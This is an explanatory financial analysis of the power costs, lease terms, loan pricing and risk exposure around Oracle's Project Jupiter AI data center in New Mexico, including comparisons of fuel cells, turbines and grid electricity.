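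The credit goes to the plant's owner, often a financier. Oracle's share of the benefit depends on the price in its contract with the owner, and should be large if several financiers compete for the project.

The credit is hard to defend as climate policy. A new combined-cycle plant would emit about 10% less carbon dioxide per MWh than fuel cells at 54% efficiency, but gets no such credit. The better arguments for subsidizing fuel cells are that they produce very little local air pollution and make carbon capture easier, though the credit does not require it.

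### Combined-cycle turbines and the grid

The same formula gives a rough cost for a combined-cycle plant, assuming a heat rate of 6.3 million Btu per MWh and a service cost of $50 per kilowatt a year. The capital cost used is between the older estimate of $3,500 per kilowatt of data center and SemiAnalysis's newer figure of about $5,000 for an on-site gas plant. The grid price is an assumed rate for a large industrial customer.

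| Source | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Fuel cells without the tax credit | $121 |
| Fuel cells with the tax credit | $102 |
| Combined-cycle turbines | $83–105 |
| Grid | about $80 |

Fuel cells are the most expensive choice without the credit, which brings their cost down to about that of a combined-cycle plant at the newer, higher price. The comparison slightly favors fuel cells because the turbine prices are for a plant that can run a whole data center, while the fuel cell price does not include extra reserve capacity.

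A new campus could also have to pay more than the grid price. Utilities increasingly make large customers pay for the power plants and lines built to serve them. Oracle may have to post $7 billion of collateral to guarantee its payments for grid power at its Wisconsin site, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026). That is close to the low estimate for the cost of all of Project Jupiter's fuel cells. Oracle wouldn't lose the collateral if it made its payments, but it needs cash for chips and would rather not tie up $7 billion.

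According to 董, Sridhar told investors in October that Bloom could now compete even in states with very cheap electricity and was shipping its first equipment to Texas. The Texas order shows that a customer accepted Bloom's price, but it is weak evidence that Bloom's electricity is cheap there, because Sridhar said on the same call that customers care about speed more than anything else.

### Is speed worth the extra cost?

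Sridhar supported his argument with a figure from Nvidia's chief executive, who had said at a conference in Berlin that a one-gigawatt data center loses $10 billion of revenue for every quarter it is late. Nvidia sells the chips and Bloom sells the power equipment, so both benefit when customers see delay as expensive.

Nvidia's figure also looks high for a company like Oracle. It implies annual revenue of $40 million per megawatt, while SemiAnalysis estimates $10 million to $12 million for an AI cloud, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt each quarter. Oracle's contract with OpenAI implies a similar amount, about $3.3 billion per gigawatt each quarter. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* puts the contract's value at $300 billion, with Project Jupiter at its core, and press reports at the time of the signing said it covered roughly 4.5 GW over about five years. Nvidia's figure may instead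 count what an AI company earns from its own users, which should be more than it pays for computing.

Even the lower figure is far larger than the extra cost of the electricity. Fuel-cell power at $121 per MWh costs $41 more than the assumed grid price. For a data center using 1 GW around the clock, that adds about $360 million a year, or $90 million a quarter.

But the comparison has to cover the plant's whole life, because Oracle could pay the higher price for 20 years to gain the time once. Discounted at 8%, those extra payments are worth about $3.5 billion today, or $1.9 billion with the tax credit. They should be compared with the profit from opening earlier rather than the revenue, since a data center that opens late also avoids some costs. The table assumes a 30% profit margin.

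| Revenue per GW each quarter | Profit at 30% | Time saved to break even, no credit | Time saved to break even, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5–3 billion (SemiAnalysis) | $0.75–0.9 billion | about 13 months | about 7 months |
| $10 billion (Nvidia) | $3 billion | about 3.5 months | about 2 months |

Even without Nvidia's figure, fuel cells are therefore probably worth the price if they bring a data center into service more than about a year before the grid could. A company that later connects to the grid would pay the higher price for fewer years, so a shorter head start could justify the fuel cells.

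Nvidia's figure also counts all delayed revenue as lost. If a five-year contract starts a quarter late but still runs for five years, most of the revenue arrives later. A delay is still expensive, because the customer may go elsewhere and chips already bought lose value while they sit unused, but it should cost well below $10 billion.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that the data center lacks only electricity and that fuel cells will supply it soon. That was apparently true in Utah. At Project Jupiter, the buildings are unfinished and the fuel cells still need a permit and a pipeline. Oracle can argue that a new turbine order would take even longer. The advantage would then be the time saved compared with those turbines, and the 55 days Bloom needed in Utah are little help in estimating that.

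### The lease and the force majeure notice

According to a Bloomberg report of 24 September 2026, Oracle wanted to delay payments if the Project Jupiter campus missed its planned 2028 opening, but it was not trying to leave as the main tenant. It was uncertain whether Oracle's force majeure notice would free it from any payments. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* carries Reuters' summary of the report. Accounts from October that Oracle had sought protection in case the campus is not built trace back to the same report.

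Two weeks earlier, Oracle had told investors that the site was "definitely on track". On the day of the report, it said it was "reimagining" the power plan.

A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances. It also reported that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and that Oracle is responsible for the cost of the debt. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle must pay rent whether or not the site has power. Economía Digital's *Oracle tendrá que pagar por un centro de datos sin electricidad* (2026) reports that Oracle must cover the costs of an idle site for three years. The reports agree that Oracle must pay even without electricity, but the three-year figure is hard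 to reconcile with the lease's 18-year term.

The notice affects a fairly small part of those payments. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% after completion. Force majeure extends the period at the lower rate and postpones the higher one:

- **Blue Owl's return during development:** 9% of $3 billion = $270 million a year
- **Blue Owl's return after completion:** 11% of $3 billion = $330 million a year
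- **Difference:** $60 million a year

Interest on the $18 billion of project loans would be about $1.3 billion a year at an assumed rate of 7%. If Reuters' source is right, the notice does not relieve Oracle of that interest. The notice probably helps Oracle more legally than financially. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) quotes the bank RBC Capital Markets as writing that Oracle's "own risk assessment has shifted enough to warrant legal cover."

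### Who loses if the campus is late

| | What is at stake | If the campus is late | If it never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Sales of up to 2.45 GW | Sells machines elsewhere while demand lasts | Loses its largest planned Oracle site |
| Owner of the fuel cells | $7–9 billion of machines | Holds idle machines if it has already taken delivery | Has to sell or move them |
| Blue Owl | About $3 billion of equity | Earns the lower return for longer | Depends on Oracle to keep paying |
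| Banks | $18 billion of loans | Depend on Oracle to cover the interest | Depend on Oracle to cover the debt |
| Oracle | Rent, debt costs and chips | Pays before it earns revenue | Pays for a campus it cannot use |
| OpenAI | Computing capacity | Has less of it | Has to find it elsewhere |
| Doña Ana County | Jobs and payments from the project | Receives some of them later | Loses most of them |

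Bloom's position is the safest of these as long as fuel cells are scarce. It usually sells to a financier, which must take delivery even when a site is late. Scarcity also seems to help Bloom's prices. Its operating margin rose from 8.9% to 23.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although Bloom attributes the rise to overheads growing much more slowly than sales.

A financier can also take on risk before the customer is fully committed. AEP's January purchase was unconditional, but its 20-year contract to sell the plant's output still depended on conditions it expected to meet by mid-2026. If the customer had dropped out before then, AEP would still have had to pay for the fuel cells.

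No company has announced who will finance the fuel cells at Project Jupiter. About 20 banks provided the $18 billion in late 2025, when the campus was still going to use gas turbines, so they cannot have based the amount on the price of Bloom's fuel cells. The power plant may well need separate financing of $11 billion or more. Such a deal would be strong evidence that lenders expect the plant to get its permit and pipeline.

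The cost of the campus may also have risen. *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns* (Hess, 2026) attributes higher-than-expected costs to local concerns about the campus's energy needs. The lease makes Oracle responsible for power, so Oracle probably has to pay for most such overruns.

### What the banks think of the loans

By 18 September the banks were privately quoting the Project Jupiter loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Healthy loans normally trade close to their full value. The discount totals between $1.6 billion and $2.0 billion, and whoever sells at that price takes the loss.

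Banks usually sell much of a loan this large to other investors. That effort stalled because investors worried about Oracle's growing debt and weaker credit, according to 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The banks therefore hold more of the debt than they had planned.

These quotes came six days before Bloomberg reported the force majeure notice, so news of the notice did not cause the discount. The explanation about Oracle's credit fits the lease. If Oracle must pay whether or not the campus has electricity, lenders should worry more about whether Oracle can pay than about when the gas arrives.

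The price faced a public test in November, when the Dutch bank ING put about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million up for auction, with bids due on the 19th, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). One was a $25 million piece of the New Mexico debt. *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (星島日報, 2026) reported that ING and the French bank Société Générale wanted to sell up to $800 million between them, some tied to Oracle projects.

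The auctions alone are not evidence that borrowers are in trouble, because a bank may sell good loans when it has lent too much to one industry. The price of the New Mexico piece would be better evidence, but the piece is so small ($25 million, or 0.14% of the project's loans) that one eager or reluctant buyer could move its price.

### Oracle's debt

Ehsan reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter that ended in August 2026. That was $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Its interest expense for the quarter rose 55% from a year earlier to $1.4 billion. On 3 November, it priced another $20 billion of shares and bonds.

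The fuel cells are affordable by that measure, since supplying all 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter would cost about a quarter to a third of what Oracle spent in those three months. The greater risk is that Oracle will have to pay for a finished campus, and perhaps for chips, while no customer is paying it. Oracle will own the chips at the site, according to Epoch AI, so it would bear their loss in value unless OpenAI had prepaid for them.

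S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB− in July, one step above "junk", the grade for riskier borrowers. Some investors cannot hold junk bonds, so another cut would force them to sell and make new borrowing more expensive. Peck reports that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in late September. If they pay about 6% interest, a buyer at that price earns roughly 8% a year. Part of the discount reflects general interest rates, which affect long bonds most, but the 8% financing rate in the electricity calculation still seems about right for Oracle.

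Much of what Oracle owes for Project Jupiter is hard to see in its debt because the developer borrowed the $18 billion, while Oracle committed to a lease that has not fully begun. Paying a financier over time for electricity or fuel cells would also spread out the cost, but Oracle would still owe it. Ehsan notes that Oracle's managers want partners to supply some of the capital, so Oracle eventually bears a partner's higher borrowing costs.

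Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that Oracle would not want to make lease payments on a project that does not exist and earns nothing. Oracle's bondholders may welcome a delay in these payments, but it would be bad news for the banks that lent to Project Jupiter, because their loans depend on Oracle's money.

### OpenAI and the county

If OpenAI pays only for the computing it receives, as is usual in cloud contracts, it has less to lose from a delay than Oracle does. The companies have not published their contract. OpenAI could also become unable to pay. It expected to spend $278 billion more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030, according to an internal presentation that 高 describes in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. In the same forecast, its annual revenue grows from $36 billion to $350 billion. If growth falls well short and investors stop covering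 the difference, Oracle could have a completed campus with working fuel cells and no customer able to pay for it. Oracle could look for other tenants, but few companies need more than a gigawatt of computing at one site.

The company normally repays industrial revenue bonds like those Doña Ana County approved, and local taxpayers do not owe the money if it defaults. The county mainly risks losing the jobs and payments it expected in return for the bonds' tax advantages.

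Local businesses are more directly exposed. *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Oracle has awarded more than $994 million of contracts in the state. Contractors often hire people and buy equipment before they receive most of the money. If construction stopped, their losses would depend on how much Oracle had already paid and on the cancellation terms in each contract.
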